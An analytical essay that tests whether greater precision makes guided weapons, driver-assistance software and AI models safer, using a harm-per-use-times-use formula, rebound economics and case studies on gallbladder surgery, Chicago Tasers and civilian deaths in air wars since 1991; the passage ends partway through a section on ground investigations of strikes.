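# Greater precision as a safety argument: the record of guided weapons, driver assistance and AI

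## What does it mean to say that a more precise system is safer?

The precision argument is the claim that a system is safer because it does what people intend more exactly, or errs less often, than whatever it replaces. Armed forces make this claim about guided bombs, carmakers about driving software and AI laboratories about language models. On 4 August 2016, Barack Obama told reporters that US forces would do everything in their power to avoid civilian casualties, then called the American air war on Islamic State, the jihadist group that at the time held parts of Iraq and Syria, "the most precise air campaign in history" (Obama administration, *The President's News Conference at the Pentagon in Arlington, Virginia*, 2016). Tesla says its supervised driving software had more than 5.2 times fewer collisions in five European countries than people driving by hand, as Alvarez reported in *Europe*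 (2026). In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the AI laboratory Anthropic called its new model "the strongest-performing model we've tested to date" on its most comprehensive test of alignment, meaning how far a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend.

Calling something precise is a safety argument only when the speaker offers precision as a reason to expect less harm. People also praise precision for other reasons. Two days into the American air war on Iran in 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called it the "most-lethal, most-complex and most-precise aerial operation in history". In the same remarks, which the Department of War published as *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, he was glad that it had "no stupid rules of engagement", the limits that commanders set on when their forces may fire. Precision here means getting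 the job done. An article on The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, says that weapons are made precise mostly to make them more lethal, and only partly to spare civilians.

Written out in full, that argument has four steps:

1. The new system errs less often than the old one.
2. Each use of it therefore does less harm.
3. The amount of use stays about the same.
4. Total harm therefore falls.

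Few speakers state all four steps. Obama's remark is about exactness, Tesla's figure is about how often cars crash, and Anthropic's is about how a model behaves in thousands of simulated scenarios. None of them includes the step that use will stay level, and a few sentences earlier Obama had cited the number of strikes so far (more than 14,000) as a sign of progress. Speakers tend to omit this step, probably because it seems too dull to mention.

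Any of the steps can fail on its own. For example, a laser-guided bomb might hit nearly every time on a desert test range. Over a country with low cloud for half the year, the laser often cannot reach the target, so in use the bomb may miss about as often as the unguided one it replaced.

Suppose that bombs always land where the crew sends them, but the crew works from a list of addresses that is a year out of date. The strikes will kill families who have moved into those houses since the list was made. The greater precision has not made each strike less harmful.

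The assumption that use stays the same can fail without anything going visibly wrong. A firm might let an AI model draft one contract a week, then get a better model and have it draft a hundred. If the new model makes half as many mistakes per contract, the firm ends up signing fifty times as many bad clauses.

If each use of a system does less harm and there are no more uses than before, total harm must fall. This reasoning can still mislead when the count leaves out some of the harm. An air force might kill fewer people per strike by bombing power stations at night, when they are almost empty. But the campaign's total deaths might not fall, because patients could die weeks later when hospitals and water pumps have no electricity.

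### Harm per use, amount of use and total harm

Harm per use is the average harm each time somebody uses a system, such as civilian deaths per strike, injury crashes per million miles, or serious mistakes per task given to an AI model. Amount of use is how much people use the system, measured in strikes, miles or tasks. Total harm is harm per use multiplied by amount of use.

Tesla makes public claims about both how much its driving software is used and the harm per use. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) describes a web page with a live counter showing more than 6.4 billion miles driven with the software on. The page also said that, with the software on and the driver supervising, "your likelihood of being in a collision goes down". A driver deciding whether to switch the software on cares about harm per mile. A health ministry planning hospital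 beds cares about total harm, as does a family living under the flight path of another country's bombers.

How safe a system looks can depend a good deal on what we choose to count as one use. Meilinger, a retired US Air Force pilot and military historian, makes the precision argument for air power at length in *Sanctuary from Above* (2015). He writes that one guided weapon has the same effect on a target as hundreds of unguided bombs. Suppose that a guided and an unguided bomb each kill the same number of bystanders on average. Guidance then leaves deaths per bomb unchanged but cuts deaths per target destroyed several hundredfold. Both measures are valid, because deaths per target show how many bystanders die for a given military job, and deaths per bomb show how many deaths to expect from the next bomb. AI models raise the same difficulty, perhaps more sharply. A model that answers a question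 in ten seconds and a model that works alone for a day on a software project have each done "one task", but the day-long job has far more chances to do damage.

A safety figure such as "five times safer" also needs a comparison group, which is the older system, drivers or strikes it is measured against. For its European figure, Tesla used its own cars driven by hand with active safety features on, in the same countries and over the same period, according to zecar, a site about electric cars. For Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, it has used "unassisted drivers", according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More*. These are different groups of people in different traffic, so a multiple calculated against one group is little guide to how the system compares with the other.

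With weapons, there are even more comparisons to choose from. A guided bomb can be compared with an unguided bomb on the same target, with the ground assault, siege or blockade that might have happened instead (the comparison Meilinger prefers), or with no attack at all. The Conversation article makes the last comparison when it says that, where a crew cannot tell who is inside a building, only the choice not to shoot is sure to protect the people inside. A single air strike could easily be safer for civilians than an artillery barrage and more dangerous than no attack, so two honest people could disagree about whether it was "safer".

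AI laboratories mostly compare a new model with their own earlier ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, which announced a model released two months before Opus 5.5, ranks that model above three of the company's others for following Anthropic's written statement of how its models should behave. This comparison is useful to a developer, but a firm considering giving its bookkeeping to the model would rather know how it compares with a human bookkeeper.

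### How a guided weapon finds its aim point

Once an unguided bomb leaves the aircraft, its path depends on the speed and height of release and on the wind, so the crew can aim it only by choosing where and when to drop it. A guided weapon carries a sensor, a small computer and movable fins, which it uses to correct its path on the way down.

In laser guidance, the crew that drops the weapon, a second aircraft or a soldier on the ground keeps a laser beam on the target. A detector in the weapon's nose picks up the reflected light, and the fins steer towards the bright spot until impact. Because the weapon follows the spot, it can hit a moving target. A writer in The Conversation watched a British crew in Nevada fire a Hellfire missile from a drone at 20,000 feet and hit a man on a moving motorcycle in Syria. The weakness is that even light cloud can break up the beam.

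Satellite guidance needs no laser beam. The best-known example is the Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, a tail kit that ground crews bolt onto an ordinary bomb of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 pounds. Before release, the crew loads the target's coordinates. As the bomb falls, a satellite receiver tracks its position, gyroscopes and motion sensors fill in between signals, and the fins steer it towards the coordinates. The guidance works through cloud and sandstorms. But the kit can't detect what is at the coordinates, so the bomb will go there even if the target lorry has driven off or a school bus has pulled up. Some later versions add a laser seeker so that they can also hit moving targets. According to Meilinger, US forces first used one in Iraq in August 2008.

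Guidance has greatly reduced the typical miss. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the American government's study of its bombing in the Second World War, found that only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets in Europe fell within 1,000 feet, roughly 300 metres, of the aim point. For the JDAM, Meilinger gives a standard figure of five metres and adds that its crews report better. The Conversation article puts it at 10 to 30 metres. The US Air Force's specification is five metres or less with a satellite signal and 30 metres or less without one, which may explain much of the disagreement. These specifications are given as circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the aim point inside which half the weapons land, while the other half land outside it, some of them well outside.

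All of these numbers measure accuracy, which is how close a weapon lands to its aim point. The Conversation article uses "precision" to mean the size and predictability of the blast. A 2,000-pound bomb can kill several hundred metres away, so people in the next street are in much the same danger whether it misses by five metres or 30. Accuracy also does not measure whether the aim point was the right one. On 29 August 2021 a working American Hellfire missile killed ten Afghan civilians after the crew and its intelligence sources had mistaken a family's Toyota for the car of an important Islamic State target. An air force that wants to destroy a hospital will also do it more reliably with a guided bomb. Meilinger, who has great confidence in these weapons, accepts that they are only as good as the intelligence behind them.

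The same gap exists in the other two cases. It hardly matters for cars, since almost everybody agrees that the aim is to arrive without hitting anything, but it matters a lot for AI models. Alignment, like accuracy, is closeness to what somebody intended, and a model can carry out a foolish or malicious instruction very faithfully. Developers try to deal with this by building in their own limits on what the model will do for a user, so the model is meant to follow the intentions of at least two parties, who may want different things.

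### Crash avoidance, partial automation and driverless cars

Carmakers' safety claims cover three kinds of technology that do different jobs. One kind, crash avoidance, acts only in an emergency. The standard example is automatic emergency braking, which uses radar or a camera to monitor the road ahead and brakes if the car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted.

Partial automation steers and controls speed continuously, for minutes or hours, while the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is in this category, since Tesla says it drives you almost anywhere "with your active supervision". A driverless car, such as a taxi that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel, drives itself with no person responsible for watching.

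The engineering body SAE International publishes the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a person is driving, even with their hands off the wheel. Emergency braking counts as Level 0 because it acts only for a moment, Level 1 functions handle either steering or speed, and Level 2 functions handle both. At Level 3, which is rare on the road, the car drives itself in certain conditions and the person may look away, but they must take over when the car alerts them. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver within set areas or conditions, and at Level 5 it would need none anywhere. Partial automation is Level 2, a driverless car is Level 4 or above, and Level 3 fits neither category.

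Whose errors a safety figure counts depends on who drives and who acts as backup. Emergency braking backs up a human driver, so a crash happens only when both fail. With partial automation, the software drives and the person is the backup, so the crash rate measures how well the two do together. It could improve because the software got better or because drivers paid closer attention, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. In a driverless car, the errors are the system's alone.

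## How can each use become safer while total harm rises?

Suppose people use a tool 1,000 times a year and it injures someone in 2% of uses, which makes 20 injuries. An improved version injures someone in only 0.5% of uses, but it is also quicker and cheaper, so people now use it 5,000 times a year. That makes 25 injuries a year, five more than before, even though each use is four times safer.

With H for total harm, N for the amount of use and h for harm per use, the sum is

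H = N × h

A fall in h lowers H only if N does not grow too much, and how much is too much has an exact answer.

### The break-even point

Let harm per use fall by a share r, so that it becomes (1 − r) × h. Total harm returns to its old level when use reaches 1/(1 − r) times what it was. The growth in use that gets it there is

1/(1 − r) − 1 = r/(1 − r)

and this growth is the break-even point. If harm per use halves, r is 0.5 and the break-even growth is 0.5/0.5, or 100%, so a doubling of use cancels the gain. For the tool, r was 75% and the break-even growth 300%, which means 4,000 uses. People went 1,000 uses past that, and at 0.5% each those uses account for the five extra injuries.

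| Fall in harm per use | Growth in use that cancels it | Use as a multiple of the old level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.1 |
| 25% | 33% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |
| 75% | 300% | 4 |
| 90% | 900% | 10 |
| 99% | 9,900% | 100 |

Growth in use can cancel a small safety gain more easily than a large one, at least where something limits use. If a system becomes a tenth safer per use, total harm returns to its earlier level once use grows by a ninth, which can happen within a year for a popular product. Drivers who still have to sit at the wheel have only so many hours in the day, so extra miles are unlikely to cancel a fivefold gain in safety, but software that works unattended doesn't have that limit.

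Public health researchers use the same formula, which they call the "risk/use equilibrium". *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* plots it as a curve and gives the example of a product 90% less dangerous than the one it replaces. Ten times as many people would have to use the new product before it did as much damage.

The h in the formula is an average, which can mislead. Suppose that a hospital does 1,000 difficult operations a year and 2% of the patients die, which is 20 people. It then starts accepting 1,000 easy cases as well, of whom 0.2% die, or two people. Deaths per operation drop from 2% to 1.1%, although no patient's operation has become any safer and two more people have died. A fall in harm per use can therefore be a side effect of wider use. (Risk compensation, people behaving less carefully because they feel better protected, works on the other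 term: it pushes h back up.)

### Uses that replace something worse

So far the new system has taken over all of the old one's work. Often the two run side by side. Let people make N₁ uses of the new system, each with average harm h₁, and let these displace D uses of the old one, each with average harm h₀. The new system has added N₁ × h₁ of harm and removed D × h₀, so total harm falls only when

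N₁ × h₁ < D × h₀

Total harm falls only if the share of new uses that replace an old use is larger than h₁/h₀, the new system's harm per use divided by the old system's. If the new system does a quarter as much harm per use, more than one in four of its uses must replace an old one.

Suppose an air force's bomber raids kill four bystanders each on average and its new drone strikes kill one. In a year it carries out 100 drone strikes, which kill 100 bystanders. If 60 of the strikes replace raids, they avert 240 deaths, so the programme reduces total deaths by 140. If only 20 replace raids, they avert 80 deaths, and total deaths rise by 20. Each strike is still four times safer than a raid, but the other 80 hit places where the air force would never have sent a raid, so the deaths they cause are all additional.

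N₁ is usually easy to count, but D is difficult because it depends on what people would have done otherwise. One well-studied case is snus, a moist tobacco that users tuck under the lip, which is far less dangerous than smoking. *The greater use of flavoured snus among ever-smokers versus never-smokers in Norway* cites a modelling estimate that 14 to 25 people who have never smoked would have to take up snus to cancel the health gain from one new tobacco user choosing it over cigarettes. By the displacement condition, that puts the harm from snus at about 4% to 7% of the harm from smoking. The Norwegian survey found 1,448 daily snus users who had never smoked, but that count doesn't show how many of them would otherwise have become smokers.

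Accurate information can raise N too. According to *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society*, people who have never smoked overestimate the danger of snus more than smokers do, so correcting the mistake might lead some of them to take it up. Both articles conclude that such uptake is unlikely to be large enough to cause net harm.

### Jevons and the rebound effect

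In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would use up Britain's coal faster, though many people expected them to make it last longer. He wrote that the coal an industry burns is the number of works multiplied by the average tons burned in each, which is H = N × h with coal in place of harm. When a blast furnace needs less coal, iron-making becomes more profitable and attracts new capital. The price of iron then falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the greater efficiency saves.

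Jevons's best illustration is Thomas Savery's early steam pump, which lost so much heat that hardly anybody could afford to run it. In his words, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engineers raised the efficiency of the steam engine at least tenfold in under a century, and steam spread to mines, mills, railways and ships. In Scotland, ironmakers cut the coal needed per ton of iron to less than a third, and the industry's total coal use then rose tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold, whereas growth of a little over threefold would have kept coal use level.

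These before-and-after figures do not show how much of the iron people bought because it was cheap, and how much a growing country with railways to build would have bought anyway. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014). The same article nevertheless counts Jevons's point about efficiency among the pioneering insights of ecological economics.

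Economists have since tried to measure what Jevons described, which they call the rebound effect. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A more efficient model should use 90 if the owner runs it as much as the old one. But cooling is now cheaper, so the owner runs it a little more and it uses 91. The extra use cancels one of the ten kilowatt-hours saved, a rebound of 10%. At a rebound of 100% the saving disappears, and above that total energy use rises, which is called backfire. The rebound can also be calculated by dividing the growth in use by the growth that would cancel the saving. If use grows by 100% when it would have to grow by 300% to cancel the saving, the rebound is 100/300, or 33%.

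Most measured rebounds are below 100%. Gillingham and colleagues selected the better-designed studies of driving and home electricity use in rich countries, most of which look at how people respond to energy prices. If people drive 1% less when running costs rise by 10%, then extra driving should offset about a tenth of the fuel saved by a gain in efficiency. Estimated this way, the direct rebound, which counts only extra use of the improved product itself, is 5% to 40%, and 5% to 25% in most of the studies.

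The rebound across a whole economy is larger. When one country burns less oil, the world price drops a little and other countries burn more. Households also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* that such effects may erode more than half of the expected energy savings. In their slides, Brockway and Sorrell (2021) put the average rebound at 58% across 21 studies that simulate a whole economy with and without a gain in efficiency. The results depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions.

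Estimates from historical data can be higher still. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, found a rebound close to 100% in the United States, with the savings gone within about three years. But the estimates depend heavily on the method. The earlier studies that Santetti surveys include estimates of 13% and 104% for the United States.

Gillingham and colleagues see little support for backfire. They note that falling energy prices alone cannot cause it, because lower prices never restore all of the lost demand. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, replied in *E2e Scholars Acknowledge the Importance of Rebound* that writers overstate the importance of the distinction between partial rebound and backfire. This objection is reasonable, because a government that plans on the full saving and gets 42% of it has a problem even if total energy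 use falls.

These numbers may not carry over to safety. Most of them describe what happens when one cost falls and nothing else about the product changes, but new technology usually changes several things at once. Gillingham and colleagues describe a Mexican programme that helped households pay for efficient appliances. Electricity use fell by only 7% after people replaced their refrigerators, and it rose after they replaced their air conditioners, perhaps because the new ones were bigger or quieter. Likewise, a guided bomb may spare bystanders, but it also takes fewer aircraft to destroy the target, and an AI model that makes fewer mistakes is often faster than the old one. These other improvements increase use without reducing harm per use, so use can pass the break-even point even when people care very little about the gain in safety.

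### Gallbladder surgery in Maryland

Gallstones can cause attacks of severe pain, and the usual cure is to remove the gallbladder. Surgeons used to do this through a long cut in the abdomen. From 1989, American hospitals rapidly adopted keyhole surgery, called laparoscopic cholecystectomy, in which the surgeon uses a camera and long instruments inserted through a few small holes. By most accounts, this operation is safer. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Outcomes of Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* pooled 11 studies with about 34,000 patients and found that the odds of death were 70% lower than with open surgery.

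Steiner and colleagues (1994), in *Surgical Rates and Operative Mortality for Open and Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy in Maryland*, studied this effect across the state using discharge records from all 54 of its acute care hospitals from 1985 to 1992. They counted gallbladder removals and deaths during the same hospital stay. Deaths per operation fell by a third, from 0.84% in 1989 to 0.56% in 1992. But the age-adjusted rate of operations rose by 28%, from 1.69 per 1,000 residents a year in 1987–1989 to 2.17 in 1992. The total number of deaths did not change significantly, which Steiner and colleagues attributed to the extra operations.

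This explanation seems a little too strong. By the break-even formula, operations would have to rise 50% to cancel a one-third cut in deaths per operation, so a 28% rise should have left total deaths about 15% lower. Maryland had about 4.8 million people, so the published rates imply roughly 68 deaths a year before and 58 after. Chance alone can easily move a count of that size by seven or eight from one year to the next, so a real fall of ten could pass unnoticed. The figures fit a rebound that cancelled a little over half of the safety gain better than one that cancelled all of it.

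The mix of patients changed too. Patients who had keyhole surgery tended to be younger than those who had the open operation, and were less likely to have an acutely inflamed gallbladder or a stone lodged in the main bile duct. Keyhole surgery still had much lower odds of death after Steiner and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, so the technique itself probably saved lives. But some of the fall in deaths per operation likely came from operating on healthier people, as in the imaginary hospital that began to accept easy cases.

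### Tasers in Chicago

A Taser fires two barbed probes on thin wires and delivers a shock that makes the muscles seize up. Police forces buy them so that officers can stop a violent suspect without a baton or a gun. In one training exercise, 17 of 32 officers without Tasers turned to their firearms when the threat was potentially lethal, compared with seven of 32 who had both weapons.

Chicago's experience was less encouraging. In March 2010 the city's police department issued about 400 Tasers to patrol officers, aiming to have one in every patrol car. Sergeants and field training officers had carried them for years. In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, Ba and Grogger (2018) examined how far patrol officers' behaviour changed relative to sergeants', since a citywide change such as a rise in crime should affect both ranks. They analysed 36,112 reports that officers had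 filed after using force between 2005 and 2015.

In the first two and a half years, Taser incidents among patrol officers rose by 0.52 a month per 100 officers. All reported use of force rose by 0.28, or just over 10%, though this increase was only marginally significant. If these estimates are right, a little under half of the new Taser incidents replaced another reported kind of force, and the rest were additional. Some of the additional incidents may have replaced force that went unreported, because Chicago's officers did not have to report a mild hold unless the suspect was hurt or claimed to be.

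Ba and Grogger explain the growth by how long each option takes the officer and how much risk of injury or a disciplinary case it carries for them. Talking someone into handcuffs can take a long time. Critics of Tasers call officers' preference for the easier option "lazy cop syndrome".

The Tasers also mostly replaced milder kinds of force, which matters for the displacement condition. Suspects were injured in 37% of the reported Taser incidents, compared with 22% of incidents involving intermediate force such as pepper spray. If that gap reflects the weapon rather than the situation, h₁ was higher than h₀ for suspects, and replacing intermediate force with Tasers could not reduce their injuries. Officers were injured less often when Tasers were used, in 17% of incidents compared with 26% for intermediate force.

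The results match this pattern. Officers' injuries per incident fell, while suspects' injuries per incident did not change. The total number of injured suspects rose slightly at first, but the rise could easily be chance. Ba and Grogger found no fall in the use of guns after Tasers were introduced, a result they also reported in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019). The reports do not record how serious any injury was, so a bruise counts the same as a fractured skull.

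In late 2012 the department bought a new Taser model and made officers qualify again. By then the manufacturer's training also covered heart and breathing risks and officers' own legal liability. After this, Ba and Grogger estimate, having Tasers reduced patrol officers' total use of force by about 14%, and officers' injuries fell significantly. They take this as a sign that training matters, though they could not isolate its effect because everybody had to requalify.

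The estimated 14% fall depends on a comparison with sergeants. Patrol officers' own rate barely changed, from 2.59 incidents a month per 100 officers before 2010 to 2.63 after the retraining, while the sergeants' rate rose from 1.62 to 2.03. The estimate holds only if patrol officers without Tasers would have increased their use of force as much as the sergeants did. The two groups followed similar trends before 2010, which gives that assumption some support but cannot prove it for the years after.

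### What total harm leaves out

Counting deaths and injuries leaves out what people gained from the extra uses. Gillingham and colleagues argue that somebody who runs a more efficient air conditioner for longer gets a cooler house, and society loses overall only if the harm to others, such as pollution, is greater than that gain. The extra patients in Maryland presumably wanted their operations. *Twenty years after Erich Muhe*, a review of the keyhole operation, lists less pain, a shorter hospital stay and an earlier return to work among its advantages over open surgery. If the added patients had been living with regular attacks, then treating 28% more people with about the same number of deaths was well worth it. It was less worthwhile for anybody whose stones would never have caused trouble.

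The case for trusting people's choices holds only when they bear the risk themselves. A surgical patient more or less does. An officer who uses a Taser where talking would have worked saves time and avoids a scuffle, but the suspect gets the shock and the fall. The officer's preference for the Taser therefore doesn't show that the gain is worth the harm.

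## Have guided weapons lowered civilian deaths per strike?

Guided weapons have almost certainly cut the number of civilians who die for each target an air force destroys, but they have not consistently lowered deaths per bomb. Between the Gulf War of 1991 and the war on Islamic State that began in 2014, the guided share of weapons in American-led air wars rose from under a tenth to nearly all, while civilian deaths per thousand weapons rose, fell and rose again. Some of that variation comes from where and how the air forces fought, and some from how people counted the dead.

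### Far fewer bombs for each target

Conetta (2017), an analyst at a small American defence think tank and a critic of the precision argument, provides some of the best numbers for it. He estimated that an air force might now need an eighth as many aircraft and 2% as many weapons to destroy a target as in the Vietnam era. On that estimate, civilian deaths per target would have risen only if a modern bomb killed more than fifty times as many bystanders as an old one, which seems unlikely even for the deadliest recent campaigns.

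The change was already visible in the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Laser-guided bombs made up 4.3% of the weapons but did 75% of the damage, according to Air Force Magazine (2000). That is more than 60 times as much damage per bomb as the other weapons did on average. The General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, later found that the F-117, a stealth aircraft that dropped laser-guided bombs, had a hit rate of 41% to 60%, not the 80% that the Pentagon had reported. The auditors still considered that highly effective.

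Total civilian deaths from air attack have also fallen since Vietnam. The political scientist Guenter Lewy, cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine, attributed a quarter of Vietnamese civilian deaths to air attack and the other 440,000 or more to fighting on land and from the sea. That implies nearly 150,000 deaths from air attack. The highest commonly used estimate for the war on Islamic State is about 13,000.

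Sewall's *Chasing Success* (2016) concluded that modern American-led air campaigns cause "surprisingly few civilian casualties" by historical standards. Sewall had run a human rights centre at Harvard and directed a 2010 study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military. She credits the US Air Force's efforts to spare civilians as well as its hardware. On her account, the service made those efforts largely because civilian deaths in the 1990s had led political and military leaders to restrict bombing, and it wanted to keep its freedom to operate.

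The Air Force's own research institute asked Sewall to write the book, but her claim is hard to dispute if the comparison is with the bombing of Dresden or Tokyo in 1945. It doesn't settle whether a strike in 2017 was safer for people nearby than one in 1991, and most of the disagreement between armed forces and their critics is about recent wars.

### Six air wars

The share of weapons that were guided is easier to establish than the number of civilians killed. For the 1991 Gulf War, *Presisjonsstyrte våpen i de senere års konflikter*, a study from Norway's defence research institute FFI, puts the share at 7% to 8%, and Air Force Magazine puts it at 9%. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a Pentagon official told cadets in 1996 it had been 2%, which looks like a slip or a narrower definition. In NATO's short Bosnian campaign of 1995, more than 90% of the weapons US forces used were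 guided. The share fell in 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to force Serbian troops out of Kosovo. *Afghanistan* (2002), from the military news site StrategyPage, gives about 30% for Kosovo and about 60% for the first six months of the war the United States began in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 29,199 weapons used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, of which 19,948 (68%) were guided. Since then, American-led coalitions have used almost only guided weapons. By the end of the 2011 campaign in Libya, NATO's European members had nearly run out of them.

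Civilian deaths are much less certain. The table gives the best available estimates and divides them by the number of weapons.

| Air war | Guided share | Weapons used | Civilians killed | Deaths per 1,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1991 | 7–9% | about 229,000 | at most 2,500–3,000 | at most 11–13 |
| Yugoslavia, 1999 | about 30% | about 23,000 | about 500 | about 22 |
| Afghanistan, October–December 2001 | about 60% | about 12,000 | 1,100–1,300 | about 90–110 |
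| Iraq, March–April 2003 | 68% | 29,199 | 3,200–4,300, including ground fire | at most 110–150 |
| Libya, 2011 | nearly all | about 7,700 | at least 60 | at least 8 |
| Iraq and Syria, from 2014 | nearly all | about 118,000 | 8,252–13,157 (Airwars) or about 1,400 (coalition) | about 70–110 or about 12 |

The death counts were compiled in very different ways. The 1991 figure is the upper limit given by Middle East Watch, a human rights group, in *Needless Deaths in the Gulf War* (1991). For 1999, Human Rights Watch, its parent organisation, verified about 500 deaths after investigating in Yugoslavia. The Libyan figure is a minimum, because the United Nations commission that produced it examined only some of the strikes.

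The figures for 2001 and 2003 are based on press reports. Conetta (2004), in *Disappearing the Dead*, put the combined deaths in the two wars at 4,300 to 5,600. Subtracting his Afghan figure leaves 3,200 to 4,300 for Iraq. Tanks, artillery and infantry killed some of those people, so the rate for bombing alone must be lower than the table's.

Even allowing for large errors, civilian death rates do not fall as the share of guided weapons rises. The lowest rates occurred in a war where hardly any of the weapons were guided and a war where almost all of them were.

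Kosovo had slightly fewer civilian deaths per strike sortie than the Gulf War but more per weapon, because aircraft in the Gulf released more than twice as many weapons on each flight. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. PBS gives 42,600 strike sorties for the Gulf War and 10,484 for Kosovo. With the table's death counts, that works out to one civilian death for every 14 to 17 strike sorties in 1991 and one for every 21 in 1999.

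### Why Afghanistan was deadlier than Kosovo

In *Operation Enduring Freedom*, Conetta (2002) asked why the bombing of Afghanistan had killed more civilians than the bombing of Yugoslavia, even though fewer bombs were used. By the table's figures, each bomb dropped on Afghanistan killed four to five times as many civilians on average. Yet the American-led force in Afghanistan used nearly twice as many guided weapons as NATO had in Yugoslavia, and by StrategyPage's count the share of intended targets hit rose from about 40% to about 75%. Conetta later concluded of guided weapons and casualties that "more of the one does not necessarily imply less of the other".

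He attributes the difference mostly to the two forces' aims. NATO wanted to make a government withdraw its troops, and it had allies who could object to a target. France objected to bombing a party headquarters in Belgrade, where planners expected up to 250 civilian casualties in nearby flats. In Afghanistan, the United States wanted to destroy the Taliban government and hunt down the leaders of al-Qaeda after the September 11 attacks, and it had few soldiers of its own on the ground.

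Conetta's *Strange Victory* (Project on Defense Alternatives) argues that striking only purely military sites and battlefields would have substantially reduced the civilian toll, partly by reducing reliance on untested local informants. These informants were key to strikes on towns and on targets that appeared at short notice. Some of America's Afghan allies reportedly used the bombers against their own rivals.

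The weapons had changed too. Satellite-guided bombs cost less than laser-guided ones but land further from the aim point on average, and Conetta argues that large warheads compensate for the lower accuracy. A 2,000-pound bomb destroys or kills almost everything within 35 metres. It has a 55% chance of disabling an unprotected soldier standing in the open between 100 and 200 metres away.

The comparison is uncertain because the deaths were counted in different ways. Human Rights Watch checked the Kosovo deaths on the ground, whereas Conetta worked from news stories to reach his Afghan count of 1,000 to 1,300. American Journalism Review objected that this count and a higher one of 3,767 did not separate careful reconstructions from rumours that had grown as reporters and officials passed them on. The higher number was an early version of the count by the economist Marc Herold, who wrote in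 *US Bombing and Afghan Civilian Deaths* of well over 3,000 people killed. Conetta was more selective, using only Western reports, weighting them by reliability and removing people who were probably fighters.

If he still counted twice as many deaths as there were, the Afghan rate would be about 50 per thousand bombs, more than double Kosovo's. Kosovo's rate would be higher only if Human Rights Watch had missed most of the dead in Yugoslavia, as the Yugoslav government implied when it claimed between 1,200 and 5,000 deaths. So the difference is probably real, though its size could easily be off by a factor of two.

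### How a death gets into the count

Measuring civilian deaths per strike depends on someone reporting the deaths. A crew at 20,000 feet can see a building collapse but not the people under it, and in Afghanistan the Air Force's daily summaries kept describing every mission as a success while civilian deaths rose. Sewall writes that when the Air Force decided in 2009 to answer complaints about its bombing, its analysts discovered that the military had never systematically collected figures on civilian deaths. They used Human Rights Watch's figures instead, and could match 25 incidents from two and a half years with 64 air strikes. The Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* acknowledged that the military had only begun to record such incidents, and that no person or office in the department was responsible for assessing them as a whole.

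The share of civilian casualties attributed to air strikes can vary widely depending on who records them. Air strikes accounted for only 6% of the casualties that the NATO-led force caused among Afghan women and children between January 2009 and early 2010, and about 16% among men, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Shows Air Strike Casualties Comparatively Low*. Those percentages are based on the force's own records. The United Nations mission in Kabul attributed 596 civilian deaths in 2009 to American-led and Afghan government forces, and 359 of them, or 60%, to air strikes. The first set of figures includes the wounded and the second only the dead, and bombs kill a larger share of the people they hit than bullets do, but I doubt that explains such a wide gap.

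The count also depends on who is classed as a civilian. Conetta's screening of the reports on Afghanistan and Iraq halved the total, which was between 8,700 and 11,500 dead at face value. Armed forces also screen reports, with less information. In August 2018 an American strike in Somalia killed four men in a vehicle, and US Africa Command announced that four "terrorists" had died. The Intercept later obtained the command's internal assessment, which described two of the men as armed and three as associated with al-Shabaab, the Islamist group the strikes targeted, on the basis of unspecified "circumstantial factors". Amnesty International interviewed seven people about the strike and concluded that three of the dead were civilians: a businessman and two well-diggers.

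Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special forces in Africa, told The Intercept that men of fighting age counted as legitimate targets if they were with suspected members of the group in areas sympathetic to it. Africa Command disputed this but would not explain its criteria. If Bolduc is right, the official count of civilian deaths leaves out many men killed by mistake.

Finally, the military decides whether a report is "credible", which officially means that a strike more likely than not harmed civilians. Officers mostly judge this from their own flight logs, video and intelligence, so they can reject a report because the log has the wrong place or date, or because nobody saw civilians on the video. Africa Command looked at 14 allegations from Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible, both from ground missions with local troops. It made neither public. Amnesty's researchers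 spoke to about 150 people, none of whom had talked to an American or Somali official about the strikes.

Counts of deaths from airstrikes can also be too high. The Yugoslav government blamed NATO bombs for 95 deaths at Dubrava prison in Kosovo. Human Rights Watch found that the bombs had killed about 19 prisoners there on 21 May 1999, and that guards and security forces had executed at least 76 others.

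### Iraq, Syria and Somalia on the ground

Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal avoided part of the reporting problem in *The Uncounted* (2017), a New York Times investigation, by starting from the strikes instead of the complaints. They visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, and in three areas that Islamic State had held they tried to examine every strike, 103 in all. One in five had killed civilians. The American-led coalition's own figures gave a rate of one strike in 157, which is 31 times lower.

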